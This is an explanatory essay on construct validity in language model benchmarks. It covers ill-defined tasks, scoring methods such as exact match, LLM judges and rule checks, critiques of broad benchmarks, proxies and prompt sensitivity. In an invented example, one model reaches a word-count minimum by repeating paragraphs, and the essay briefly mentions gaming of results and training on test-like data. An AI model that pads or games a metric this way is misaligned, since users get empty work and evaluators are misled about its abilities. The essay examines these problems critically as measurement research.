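# Ill-Defined Tasks and Construct Validity in Language Model Benchmarks

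## What a benchmark measures and what makes a task ill-defined

A benchmark for language models is a set of test items with a fixed procedure for scoring the answers. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Evaluators give the model each item as a prompt, turn each reply into a number and average the numbers into a score. Developers use the scores to advertise new models, and researchers use them to decide which training methods work. Regulators have started to rely on them too. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning* that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

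People care about a benchmark score because they read it as a sign of a broader ability, such as reasoning or following instructions, and few care about the items for their own sake. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about when a test score justifies that kind of reading. The question is harder to settle when the items have no single correct answer, as with the prompt "write a blog post about sleep of at least 400 words".

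### From construct to claim

An evaluator can't observe instruction following directly, but infers it from many pairs of prompts and replies. Testing specialists call such an ability a construct. Salaudeen and colleagues contrast constructs, such as mathematical reasoning, with criteria, which an evaluator can measure directly, such as accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a particular textbook.

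Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe a benchmark as a chain from a construct (their word is "phenomenon") to a task, a metric and finally a claim. In their example, GSM8K, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. The claim is whatever someone then concludes about the models' reasoning. For a benchmark of prompts like the one about sleep, the construct would be instruction following, and the task would be to write replies to, say, 300 such prompts. The metric might be the share of replies that are long enough according to a program's word count, and the claim might be "model A follows instructions better than model B".

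A benchmark can lose part of what it is meant to measure when its designers choose the prompts, and again when they choose the metric. They may favor prompts with length limits because these are easy to write, and leave out instructions about tone. Their word counter then does not check whether the response is a blog post about sleep. The final claim still covers everything the prompts and metric left out.

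Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, attribute much of the trouble to researchers not defining a concept explicitly before they measure it. They borrow a scheme from political science that begins with a "background concept", meaning everything people associate with a term. Researchers narrow this to an explicit definition, which lists the concept's observable signs and how they combine, before they build an instrument and take measurements. To measure how much a system's output demeans social groups, for instance, they would first choose the groups, then list linguistic patterns such as equating a group with an animal, and define the total as the sum of the occurrences. They would choose annotators and write their guidelines afterwards. Wallach and colleagues find that machine learning researchers often seem to jump from the loose concept straight to the instrument, which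 makes it hard to tell what they have measured.

Benchmark authors must make the same decisions about instruction following. They must decide whether a model has followed the sleep instruction if it writes 400 words of filler, and whether it has failed if it writes an excellent post of 390 words. An author who builds only a word counter has answered yes to both questions without stating a definition that others could dispute.

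How much this matters depends on the claim. Salaudeen and colleagues imagine a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its success is reasonable evidence that it can also solve textbook linear algebra, but much weaker evidence of human-level mathematical reasoning, which is further from what the evaluator measured. Similarly, word counts on the sleep prompt come close to establishing that a model writes 400 words when the prompt sets that minimum. Showing that the model keeps to length limits in general would require testing other lengths, upper limits and other kinds of text, and showing that it follows instructions would require much more. A measurement can therefore be good evidence for a narrow claim even if it doesn't support a wider one.

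### Well-defined and ill-defined tasks

Unlike an arithmetic problem, the sleep prompt has no single correct answer that can be checked without knowing who wants it or why. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that the product of 17 and 24 is 408. The prompt's length requirement is almost as easy to check, but "about sleep" needs some interpretation. A post on insomnia surely qualifies, and a post on choosing a mattress perhaps does. "Blog post" refers only to a loose convention. The person who typed the prompt probably also wants the post to be accurate and readable, but didn't ask for either.

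*Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) calls a task ill-defined when its goals, constraints or evaluation criteria are "under-specified, ambiguous, or inherently subjective", so someone has to interpret or judge success without a fixed objective standard. Zhou and Shbita study two examples. The first is complex instruction following, in which a model must satisfy several interdependent requirements at once. The second is turning a plain English description into a sequence diagram written in Mermaid, a text-based diagram language. One description can have several valid diagrams.

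Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, credited Walter Reitman with the first extensive discussion of what Reitman called "ill defined problems". Simon listed six marks of a well-structured problem. The first, which matters most for scoring, is that there is a clear test of whether a proposed solution succeeds, and that a machine could carry out this test. The other five require, roughly, that the solver can represent the possible states, moves and relevant knowledge in advance, that its picture of the outside world is accurate, and that all of this takes a practical amount of computation.

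Simon's main example of a problem without these marks is designing a house. The architect starts with a budget and a few facts about the family, and no one can list beforehand all the structures and materials that might be considered, which for Simon include ice and camel's hides. Most requirements emerge during the design. Some parts of the job are quite definite once the architect reaches them, such as a heating system that must keep the rooms at 70 degrees when the temperature outside falls to minus 5. Simon calls such a problem well structured in the small and ill structured in the large. The sleep prompt is also ill structured as a whole, but its 400-word minimum is definite, like the heating requirement.

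He also denied that there is a real boundary between the two kinds of problem. Even chess doesn't meet every requirement on his list. The best move exists in principle, but finding it takes too much computation, so a chess program maximizes an approximate evaluation function instead, and the highest-scoring move can still be far from the winning one. Benchmark designers make a similar substitution when they use a checkable score in place of what the user wanted. Adding requirements or a detailed grading scheme to the sleep prompt makes the task better defined but also changes it, so a model's success on the new version is only indirect evidence about the old one.

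Simon wanted to know whether the problem-solving methods of his day could handle ill-structured problems, and thought that no radically new ones were needed, whereas Zhou and Shbita are concerned with grading. A task such as writing a school essay may be easy to do tolerably well but still hard to score.

### Construct validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the source of the standard vocabulary for judging a test. It describes a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". According to the paper, construct validity must be investigated whenever no outside criterion or defined body of content is fully adequate to define the quality being tested. A test of two-digit multiplication doesn't need this investigation because the tester can list every possible problem and draw a sample, but no comparable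 list exists for instruction following.

Ill-defined tasks therefore almost always raise the problem of construct validity, but well-defined tasks can raise it too. For example, a multiplication test consists entirely of well-defined items, yet its validity is in doubt if its author presents it as a test of mathematical reasoning.

Cronbach and Meehl show the method with an invented test, X. Its scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they learn that they have failed an exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation.) The correlation alone needs no interpretation, but the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition. So the investigator collects more results. X correlates .45 with ratings of tenseness by fraternity brothers and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, which fits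 the anxiety interpretation. Its correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible, so the investigator can fairly safely reject the ambition interpretation. The pattern of results supports the anxiety interpretation because a theory of anxiety predicts it and a rival theory does not. Cronbach and Meehl call the web of predicted relations a nomological network, from the Greek word for law.

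The method works only if people agree on the network. If one psychologist counts only open assault as aggressiveness and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence will convince the second that a test is valid and the first that it is not. Benchmark users can disagree in the same way about whether instruction following means literal compliance or doing what the user evidently wanted.

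Later theorists have interpreted the concept differently, and Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, sorts them into three camps. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid only if the construct really exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence justifies the conclusions people draw from a score. Freiesleben prefers the third approach, the original network. He argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, and that the Messick and Kane approach offers little help in working out what the construct is. He advises drawing up the network before writing any test items, starting from theories of human abilities. Psychology has a mature theory of reasoning to borrow,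 though he concedes that a network for language models may end up different. A comparable starting point for instruction following is less obvious.

Bean and colleagues define a benchmark's construct validity as the degree to which its score provides evidence for claims about the construct, a definition that does not depend on settling this dispute. Validity in this sense comes in degrees, which is consistent with Cronbach and Meehl's earlier warning against concluding that a test simply "is valid".

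Evidence about validity comes in several kinds, of which four recur in the literature on benchmarks.

- **Content validity** is the extent to which the items cover the construct, so a benchmark made up only of minimum lengths, like the one in the sleep prompt, has little of it as a test of instruction following.
- **Convergent validity** is agreement with other measures of the same construct: models that do well on the sleep prompt and its siblings should also do well when experienced editors judge whether they carried out a brief.
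- **Discriminant validity** is the absence of strong agreement with measures of something else, so the scores should not simply reproduce a ranking of models by how long their replies usually are.
- **Predictive validity** is the power to forecast results outside the test, for example how often people who ask a model for blog posts have to repeat or correct their instructions.

The second and third belong together, as Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They held that every test combines a trait with a method, and that both affect the score. In a 1937 study of animal drives that they cite, hunger and thirst were both measured with an activity wheel, and the two measures correlated .87. This was about as high as each measure's correlation with itself on retesting (.83 and .92), so the measures barely distinguished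 the two drives. Campbell and Fiske attributed this to the wheel. The same could happen if one automatic grader that favors long replies scored both "instruction following" and "writing quality". The two scores would rise and fall together regardless of the models' abilities.

### Reliability against validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same result. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) separates two sources of error that bear on it differently: particularities of a question, such as confusing phrasing, and passing circumstances, such as a test-taker being tired. In simplified form,

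score = construct + confounds + chance,

where a confound is anything other than the construct that also moves the score. Repeating the test and averaging shrinks the chance term. A confound that is present every time survives any amount of repetition.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator runs two models three times on 100 prompts like the one about sleep, and counts a reply as a success if it is long enough. Readers then judge whether each reply from the third run carried out the whole instruction.

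| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Readers' count for run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96 | 97 | 96 | 22 |
| Model B | 71 | 70 | 71 | 68 |

The word counter is very reliable, since no model's score changes by more than one point across the three runs. Model A reaches the minimum by repeating paragraphs, while model B writes proper posts that sometimes fall short at 380 words. The score is a good measure of whether a model reaches the minimum length, but it ranks the models in the wrong order on instruction following. A fourth run would make that order look better supported without correcting it.

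*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats reliability as necessary but insufficient for validity. If model B had scored 40, 75 and 58 on the three runs, a single run would be poor evidence about anything. Campbell and Fiske put reliability and validity on one scale, where reliability is agreement between two very similar methods of measuring a trait and validity is agreement between two very different methods. Three runs of a word counter are nearly identical methods, so their agreement shows only reliability.

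Most real cases are less extreme than those in the table, and Cronbach and Meehl show how to put rough bounds on them. Take a test of creativity, defined as something independent of knowledge. If its scores correlate .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16 percent of the reliable variation in the scores (.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. If they correlate .60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, a tentative lower bound for the share that reflects creativity is 36 percent (.60 squared). That share therefore seems to lie between 36 and 84 percent. The range is wide, but it is more informative than simply calling the test valid.

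### Ways of scoring an answer

Much can go wrong with the metric even when the task is well defined. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), who maintain a widely used library for running benchmarks, call the central difficulty the Key Problem. People can express the same idea in many different words, and the best automatic tools for recognizing that two sentences mean the same thing are language models, which are also what is being evaluated. Each common scoring method works around this problem, and each has drawbacks.

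*Exact match* is the simplest scoring method. A program compares the reply with the answer key, character by character, and awards a point if they agree. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3 percent of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed used it, alone or with other metrics. Models rarely reply with only "408", so the program usually has to extract the answer first, for instance by looking for whatever follows the words "the answer is". A correct reply in an unexpected form then scores zero. Careful authors normalize both the reply and the key before comparing them. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a scorer for mathematics problems that simplifies expressions symbolically, so that equivalent forms can count as equal. Exact match cannot score a post about sleep, because there is no answer key to compare it with.

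*Comparing option probabilities* works for multiple-choice questions and does not require the model to write anything. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or piece of a word. For each option, the evaluator adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of its tokens:

log P(option | question) = Σ log P(token | question, earlier tokens of the option).

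The option with the highest total counts as the model's answer. Each token adds a negative number to the total, so longer options tend to score lower, and some evaluators correct for length. Others compare only the probabilities of the letters A to D. Both methods only rank the given options, and the model might have written something else without them. Biderman and colleagues note that many companies that sell access to their models do not reveal the probabilities these methods require. An evaluator could adapt the sleep prompt to this format by offering four finished posts and asking which one meets the instruction, but that would test whether the model can recognize a suitable post, not whether it can write one.

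*Rule-based checks* use a program to test a decidable property of the reply, such as its length, the presence of a keyword or whether a diagram obeys the grammar of its language. IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, consists of such checks. They take little compute and always give the same result on the same text. Someone still has to choose the conventions, such as whether a hyphenated compound is one word and whether the title of the blog post counts toward the 400 words. Exact match, option probabilities and rule-based checks together make up heuristic scoring, which means scoring by fixed rules.

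An *LLM judge* is a large language model (LLM) that grades another model's output. In the version that Hua and colleagues use, the judge receives the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decides whether the reply and the answer mean the same thing. This addresses the Key Problem directly, but it requires trusting one model to assess another. The sleep prompt has no correct answer to give the judge, so the judge has to work from a general request to rate the post or from a rubric, a list of separate criteria such as "the post is about sleep" and "the post does not repeat itself". Comparing a reply with a known answer is quite different from deciding whether a post is any good, so a judge's success at the first is weak evidence that it can do the second.

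In *human rating*, people judge the answers. Hua and colleagues had annotators compare each answer with the known correct one and settled the few disagreements by majority vote. Rating takes more preparation when there is no known answer. Wallach and colleagues list choosing annotators (experts, the people affected or paid crowdworkers), writing guidelines with examples and counterexamples, training the annotators, and running pilot studies to find ambiguities. Biderman and colleagues note that accurate human studies are slow and expensive, and that people can also be biased, particularly about complicated matters such as factual correctness.

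Benchmarks for ill-defined tasks often mix these methods within a single item. Zhou and Shbita reproduce an item from ComplexBench, a benchmark of prompts that combine several constraints. In it, the model must discuss four classical Chinese novels in at least 500 characters, and the reply is scored with six yes-or-no questions. A short script checks the length, and an LLM judge answers the other five questions, including whether the reply is logically consistent throughout and whether everything in it is accurate.

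## The case that benchmarks of broad abilities lack construct validity

The General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE), released in 2018, combined nine English tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It gave each model a single average score, which many researchers treated as a measure of how well the model understood language. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) argues that no finite set of tasks can support that interpretation.

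### A finite test of a general ability

The title of Raji and colleagues' paper comes from a children's book in which Grover, a *Sesame Street* character, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. Each room displays a few objects under a rather arbitrary heading, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outdoors. Raji and colleagues argue that adding tasks does not make a benchmark general, just as adding rooms would not make the museum complete.

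A dataset contains items that particular people chose, in a format they chose. Nobody has a list of everything that language understanding includes, so nobody can say how much of it the items cover or whether they are typical. GLUE's designers mostly chose tasks that already had datasets, rather than deriving tasks from a theory of what understanding a language requires. A different selection would have produced different averages and perhaps a different top-ranked model. A model's score is therefore evidence about its performance on the selected tasks, and the data do not support calling that performance "general". Raji and colleagues object to presenting such benchmarks as milestones on the way to general ability, though they don't deny that the benchmarks are useful.

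A finite set of test items can't be the problem by itself, though. A poll of a thousand voters supports claims about millions because the pollster can describe the population and sample from it. The argument is strong when nobody has described the population, as with language understanding or instruction following. Psychologists faced the same problem with anxiety, and Cronbach and Meehl proposed their network of predicted relations for such cases. So the argument shows that a high average is not enough and that benchmark authors need to provide further evidence, but not that they could never provide it.

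Emily Bender, a linguist and co-author of the paper, told The Markup in *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) that a benchmark's creators had not established that it measures understanding. Her objection places the burden of proof on the creators. She also said that language models don't know how to reason, but her first claim does not depend on the second, because a benchmark can fail to demonstrate an ability that the models do have.

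### The assumptions inside a score

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, offer a more precise account of where the trouble enters. They write about automated decisions on people, in courts and hospitals for instance, but their analysis applies to any number that stands for something unobservable. Between the construct and the number lies a measurement model, a set of assumptions that links the construct to things an observer can record. Suppose a researcher uses recorded income as a measure of socioeconomic status. The researcher has then assumed that

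status = true income, and true income = recorded income.

Income can be a poor measure of status, and recorded wages can be a poor measure of income. An artist with a large fortune but low earnings has a higher status than their income suggests. A British benefits system that added up wages over a rolling month could count two monthly paychecks as one month's income.

An evaluator who reports the share of word-count checks passed as "instruction following" assumes that following instructions consists of passing those checks and that the checker makes no mistakes. Jacobs and Wallach find that computer scientists often treat a construct and its measurement as the same thing, which prevents them from asking whether the measurement matches the construct.

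A plausible score is weak evidence that a test measures what it claims to measure. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, draws on several criminological theories, and its scores probably look sensible. But its developers defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, a definition that includes false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. Comparing COMPAS with other risk scores would not expose this problem if those scores also relied on arrests. Similarly, benchmarks can agree with each other because they share a format or a grader.

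Some constructs are also hard to measure because people disagree about what the word means. Jacobs and Wallach discuss fairness as an example. They ask authors to state which understanding of fairness they have adopted, rather than to give up on measuring it. They also argue that many disputes over formulas for fairness are disputes about values. Whether a 390-word post about sleep follows an instruction to write 400 words is partly a dispute of this kind, so a more accurate word counter would not settle it.

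### Whether researchers agree on what their tasks are

Subramonian, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, asked people who work on language processing how contested their tasks are. Of the 46 respondents, 32 described themselves as academic researchers. Given eight established tasks, respondents rated the ones they knew from 1 to 6 on how clearly and consistently the field defines them.

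No task received a 6 from every respondent. Natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, had the lowest average rating at 3.93. Several of GLUE's tasks are of this type. Sentiment analysis averaged 4.28, summarization 4.5, and machine translation 5.26, the highest. Respondents differed on how much agreement there was about inference and sentiment analysis, with individual ratings for both ranging from 2 to 6.

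Subramonian and colleagues separate disagreement about what a task is from disagreement about how to measure it. Summarization illustrates disagreement about the task itself. XSum's creators wrote that their summarization benchmark tests whether models can produce novel wording and handle various domains, whereas CNN/Daily Mail's creators emphasized knowledge from outside the text. A researcher who thinks a summary should only select the key sentences may consider XSum invalid however carefully its creators built it. Machine translation illustrates disagreement about measurement. Survey respondents thought the task was well defined but rated its metrics poorly, which fits earlier findings that automatic translation scores match human judgments badly.

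The survey is small and probably overrepresents English speakers in the United States. Comparing everyone's definitions was not feasible, so the researchers asked how clear the tasks seemed, which is only a proxy for agreement. Two people can both find summarization clear but mean different things by it, so the ratings may understate the disagreement. The survey also did not cover anything as open-ended as writing a useful reply, which respondents would presumably have rated as less clear.

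Benchmarks can also change how people define a task. Subramonian and colleagues suggest that SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, shifted researchers' idea of question answering from searching for information to reading comprehension. Researchers who learned what a task was from a benchmark may find the benchmark a good match for that reason, so their approval is weak evidence of its validity.

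### What two reviews of the literature found

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 whose main subject is the shortcomings of benchmarks. The review comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and was written partly for policy makers. It sorts the criticisms into nine groups, including poor documentation, commercial pressure and the gaming of results. Under weak construct validity, it cites a close analysis of four benchmarks for social bias in language models, which found that the benchmarks left terms such as "stereotype" unspecified. It also cites a finding that scores on many popular safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability, so a developer could present a more capable model as a safer one.

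One of their examples, from medical imaging, shows how a model can get a high score for the wrong reason. A classifier that appeared to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy was relying on the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition, which were visible in most of the positive images. The original score could not show whether the classifier was detecting collapsed lungs or drains, but its performance fell by more than 20 percent when researchers removed the images with drains.

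The review can't show how common such faults are, because Eriksson and colleagues started from well-cited critical papers, followed citations in both directions and left out papers that merely proposed new benchmarks. More than half of the papers they collected date from 2023 or later, which shows that concern has grown but not that benchmarks have become worse.

Bean and colleagues counted how often benchmark authors follow particular practices. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening for relevance with GPT-4o mini left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers then answered 21 questions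 about each article, covering the steps from construct to task, metric and claim.

| Stage | What the reviewers recorded | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The article defines it | 78.2% |
| Construct | The definition is contested | 47.8% of the definitions |
| Task | The items are complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Task | The authors drew items only from readily accessible datasets | 12.3% |
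| Task | The authors used random sampling, alone or with other methods | 17.1% |
| Metric | The article uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Claim | The article offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Claim | The article compares the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

Together, the first two rows imply that only about 41 percent of the articles give their construct a widely agreed definition. The rest either give no definition or adopt one that other researchers could reasonably reject. A contested definition is still better than none, because it gives readers something specific to dispute.

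The figures on sampling are relevant to the argument of Raji and colleagues because researchers who collect whatever items are at hand can't say what larger set those items represent. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that students take without calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark made from them gives little indication of how well a model handles larger numbers.

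The figure of 53.4 percent is probably too high, because the reviewers accepted quite different things as evidence, including authors' suggestions that their design better captured what users intend. Comparisons that would test such a suggestion were each far less common, with 35.2 percent of articles comparing the benchmark with others for similar constructs and 32.4 percent comparing it with a human baseline.

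An article that doesn't argue for its benchmark's validity may still describe a valid benchmark. A test in which models write database queries from plain English questions, scored by whether the queries return the right data, needs little defense if its author claims only that models can write such queries. The review measured how often authors argue that their benchmarks are valid, not how often the benchmarks are valid. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) overlooks this difference when it concludes that a lack of construct validity, or of evidence for it, makes many benchmarks "largely useless". The review's counts better support the milder judgment in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) that the validity of most benchmarks remains underdeveloped.

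The review's own measurements are only moderately reliable. Two reviewers independently read a random sample of 46 articles, and their answers agreed with a mean Brennan–Prediger kappa of .524. This statistic corrects the observed agreement for the agreement that guessing would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − 1/q) / (1 − 1/q),

where q is the number of possible answers. It equals 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, .524 corresponds to the reviewers agreeing about 76 percent of the time. Deciding whether a definition is contested takes more judgment than noting which metric an article uses, so the 47.8 percent deserves less confidence than the 16.0 percent.

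Bean and colleagues note that their sample also omits benchmarks that industry laboratories released without formal peer review and those published in specialized journals. The automated screening may have discarded relevant articles too, although its choices matched human labels fairly well on a test set of 50 articles, with an F1 score (which accounts for both missed and wrongly included articles) of 84 percent. The omitted benchmarks might be better or worse than those in the sample. Still, peer reviewers had accepted every article in the sample, so the gaps in reporting are not confined to hasty or obscure work.

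### Three sources of failure in ill-defined tasks

Zhou and Shbita argue that evaluations of ill-defined tasks are flawed because they use narrow data, metrics that merge different qualities, and unstable LLM judges.

They call the data narrow because each instruction-following benchmark covers a small part of what people actually ask for. They judge that three of the six benchmarks they compare have natural instructions, meaning prompts similar to those people write. Developers have also trained models on examples with the same structure as the test prompts. Such a model can score well and still do badly on kinds of constraint that were not in its training examples. This is a weakness in content validity, and the complaint about GLUE is much the same.

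Zhou and Shbita's work on Mermaid diagrams shows that a merged metric can hide an improvement. They had two judge models score each diagram on separate criteria, such as syntax, logic and completeness, and averaged the results into an overall score. After they adjusted the prompts, the logic scores of two small models rose, from 67.71 to 80.58 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 58.90 to 73.90 for Granite 3.3 8B, but the overall score fell. A developer who saw only the overall score would have rejected a change that corrected a serious weakness. Zhou and Shbita suspect that the models improved in logic but got worse at something else, perhaps completeness.

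A merged score can be reasonable, since someone choosing a model for everyday use has to weigh logic against completeness somehow, and an average does that. But equal weighting implies that the two matter equally to a diagram's quality, which benchmark designers need to justify. If one user needs correct logic and another needs every step in the description, the same average can't represent both needs.

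The third source of failure is the language model used as a judge. It may grade the same reply differently each time, and the grades also depend on which model the evaluator picks and how the evaluator words the grading instructions. This variation makes the scores less reliable, and a judge that consistently prefers long replies makes length a confound.

Zhou and Shbita base their diagnosis on two case studies, and on instruction following they mostly analyze existing benchmarks and other researchers' results. They also mix the complaint that scores may not measure the intended construct with the complaint that scores don't help developers find out what went wrong. Only the first concerns construct validity, because a score can be valid evidence that one model is better overall without showing why. Zhou and Shbita accept that many current evaluations can rank models.

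### When a proxy supports a claim

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that every test is a proxy. Driving examiners judge a candidate's ability from less than an hour of driving, and no one has observed intelligence or anxiety directly. If being a proxy disqualified a test, every test in psychology and education would be disqualified. So the critics need a way to tell good proxies from bad ones.

Jacobs and Wallach discuss statistical models that US health systems use to choose patients for programs that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The developers of many such models wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but predicted future costs of care instead. Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different past costs, and in one model that Obermeyer and colleagues examined, only 18 percent of the patients selected were Black. More accurate cost predictions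 would not have helped, because costs depend on access to care as well as on illness.

Cost failed as a proxy because the patients the model compared had different access to care. If they had all had the same access, cost might have ranked them by need reasonably well. Similarly, word count could be an acceptable proxy for following a writing brief among models that are all trained to write proper posts. But if one developer trains a model to pad its replies, the padding changes only that model's score, and the proxy is no longer acceptable. A proxy can therefore work for one set of models and fail for another, even when the benchmark stays the same.

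Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, turn this kind of check into a general scheme. They treat a score as support for a conclusion only in combination with further assumptions:

measurement and assumptions → conclusion.

Applied to 300 prompts like the one about sleep, the scheme separates three steps, each with assumptions of its own.

1. *Generalization* extends the score to new prompts from the same source. It is safe if the prompts are a large random sample and developers have not trained or tuned their models on them.
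2. *Extrapolation* extends it to other benchmarks of instruction following. This requires scores that hold up under different kinds of prompts and stay informative under different metrics.
3. *Conceptualization* extends it to instruction following itself. The task must then capture what matters about following instructions, the prompts must represent the full range, and the metric must reflect success.

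Freiesleben and Zezulka follow the measurement theorist Michael Kane in comparing the steps of the argument to the spans of a bridge, because one failure can bring down the whole. They test the scheme on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs that was long the main benchmark for image recognition. When researchers rebuilt its test set by the original procedure, models did about 11 to 14 percent worse, although their ranking stayed the same. The metric also matched the task poorly, because it allowed five guesses per photograph. A model that answered "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer received full credit. ImageNet error rates were therefore a poor guide to error rates on image recognition in general.

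More data can support the first two steps, but the third depends mostly on conceptual argument, and for ill-defined tasks people disagree about the concept. The critics' case is strongest against the third step and much weaker against a claim that stops at the first.

GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, is a fairly favorable example. Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but they question interpreting the results as "logical reasoning", since its creators say the difficulty comes partly from reading comprehension. Even the narrower interpretation needs qualification, as models did significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because the originals were in their training data.

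Salaudeen and colleagues discuss a similar case, GPQA, which is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry written by experts. A claim about accuracy on such questions mainly requires that the items cover the three subjects well. At least one developer has used GPQA scores to make a claim about general reasoning, which requires a nomological network. Salaudeen and colleagues describe such a network as still missing for AI constructs.

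They also describe a way to use a test without settling what it measures. If olympiad scores reliably predicted accuracy on university linear algebra, someone who cared only about linear algebra could rely on them, even if nobody agreed on what mathematical reasoning is. This is probably the best answer to Raji and colleagues, because many practical uses of a test don't require resolving the dispute over "general" abilities. But the approach does require someone to collect the outcomes and check the prediction against them.

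Familiar proxies have sometimes failed when researchers checked them. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) summarizes work by Alaa and colleagues, who found that high scores on medical exam benchmarks such as MedQA did not predict performance on real clinical records. Medical schools and hospitals rely on exams for human doctors, but those doctors also have years of supervised practice, and exam results may be informative only when combined with it. Discussing the bar exam, Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted by Eriksson and colleagues, argue that professional exams overemphasize what language models are good at, and that lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. An exam that separates competent people from incompetent ones may therefore not do the same for language models.

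## The case that models respond to wording rather than meaning

Suppose an evaluator replaces "at least 400 words" in the sleep prompt with "no fewer than 400 words". Both versions ask for the same post, and the same program can count the words in the replies. If a model reaches the minimum in 90 percent of its replies to the first version and 70 percent of its replies to the second, something other than the meaning of the request has affected its replies:

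same meaning + different score → the model uses something other than meaning.

This inference assumes that the two prompts mean the same thing, that the scoring treats both sets of replies alike, and that the difference is larger than chance would produce. Researchers use *prompt sensitivity* to mean any change in score after rewording, reordering or reformatting a prompt. *Brittleness* is the part of that change caused by the model rather than the test.

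Most benchmarks insert every question into one prompt template with fixed wording and layout. If models are sensitive to small changes in either, the template is a confound, and repeated runs with the same template won't reveal it.

The drop from 90 to 70 percent would show that wording matters as well as meaning. Researchers sometimes conclude from evidence like this that a model ignores meaning, but a model that did so would be unlikely to reach 400 words so often.

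### Misleading instructions, odd formats and paraphrases

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, changed the meaning of the instruction and checked whether the score stayed the same. They wrote more than 30 templates for natural language inference. Some described the task properly, while others asked for a different task, such as judging grammar, or inserted an irrelevant sentence about overcooking fish flakes. In most of the experiments, the models first received between 4 and 256 worked examples. The models, including GPT-3, one of the largest at the time, learned about as fast with irrelevant templates as with proper instructions.

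Given no examples, T0++, a model trained on many tasks phrased as instructions, was right 78 percent of the time when the template asked whether a sentence was grammatically correct instead of describing the actual task. It scored the same with a proper instruction. Every sentence was grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have answered yes every time and scored only 52.7 percent.

The prompts did affect the models, which performed much worse with templates that added no words. The models were also sensitive to the meaning of the answer words. Swapping "yes" and "no" lowered the median accuracy of ALBERT, a small model, by 22.2 points after 32 examples.

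Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant or misleading instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, using participants recruited online who each saw one test item and then a few control items. When the instruction was an irrelevant sentence, people mostly did the inference task anyway, much as the models had. When it was misleading, people followed it, while T0++ and a similar model, Flan-T5, tended to carry on with inference. GPT-4 behaved more like the human participants, though its results varied widely from one instruction to another. The results for irrelevant prompts therefore don't show that models fail to understand instructions, and those for misleading prompts apply mainly to older models.

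Formatting is a simpler test because changes in spacing or capitalization don't normally alter what a question means. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports that when prompts included worked examples, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, differed by up to 76 points between formats, though a gap that large was not typical. The sensitivity persisted in larger models and after instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions and good replies. How well a format worked for one model only weakly predicted how well it worked for another, so any single format could favor some models over others.

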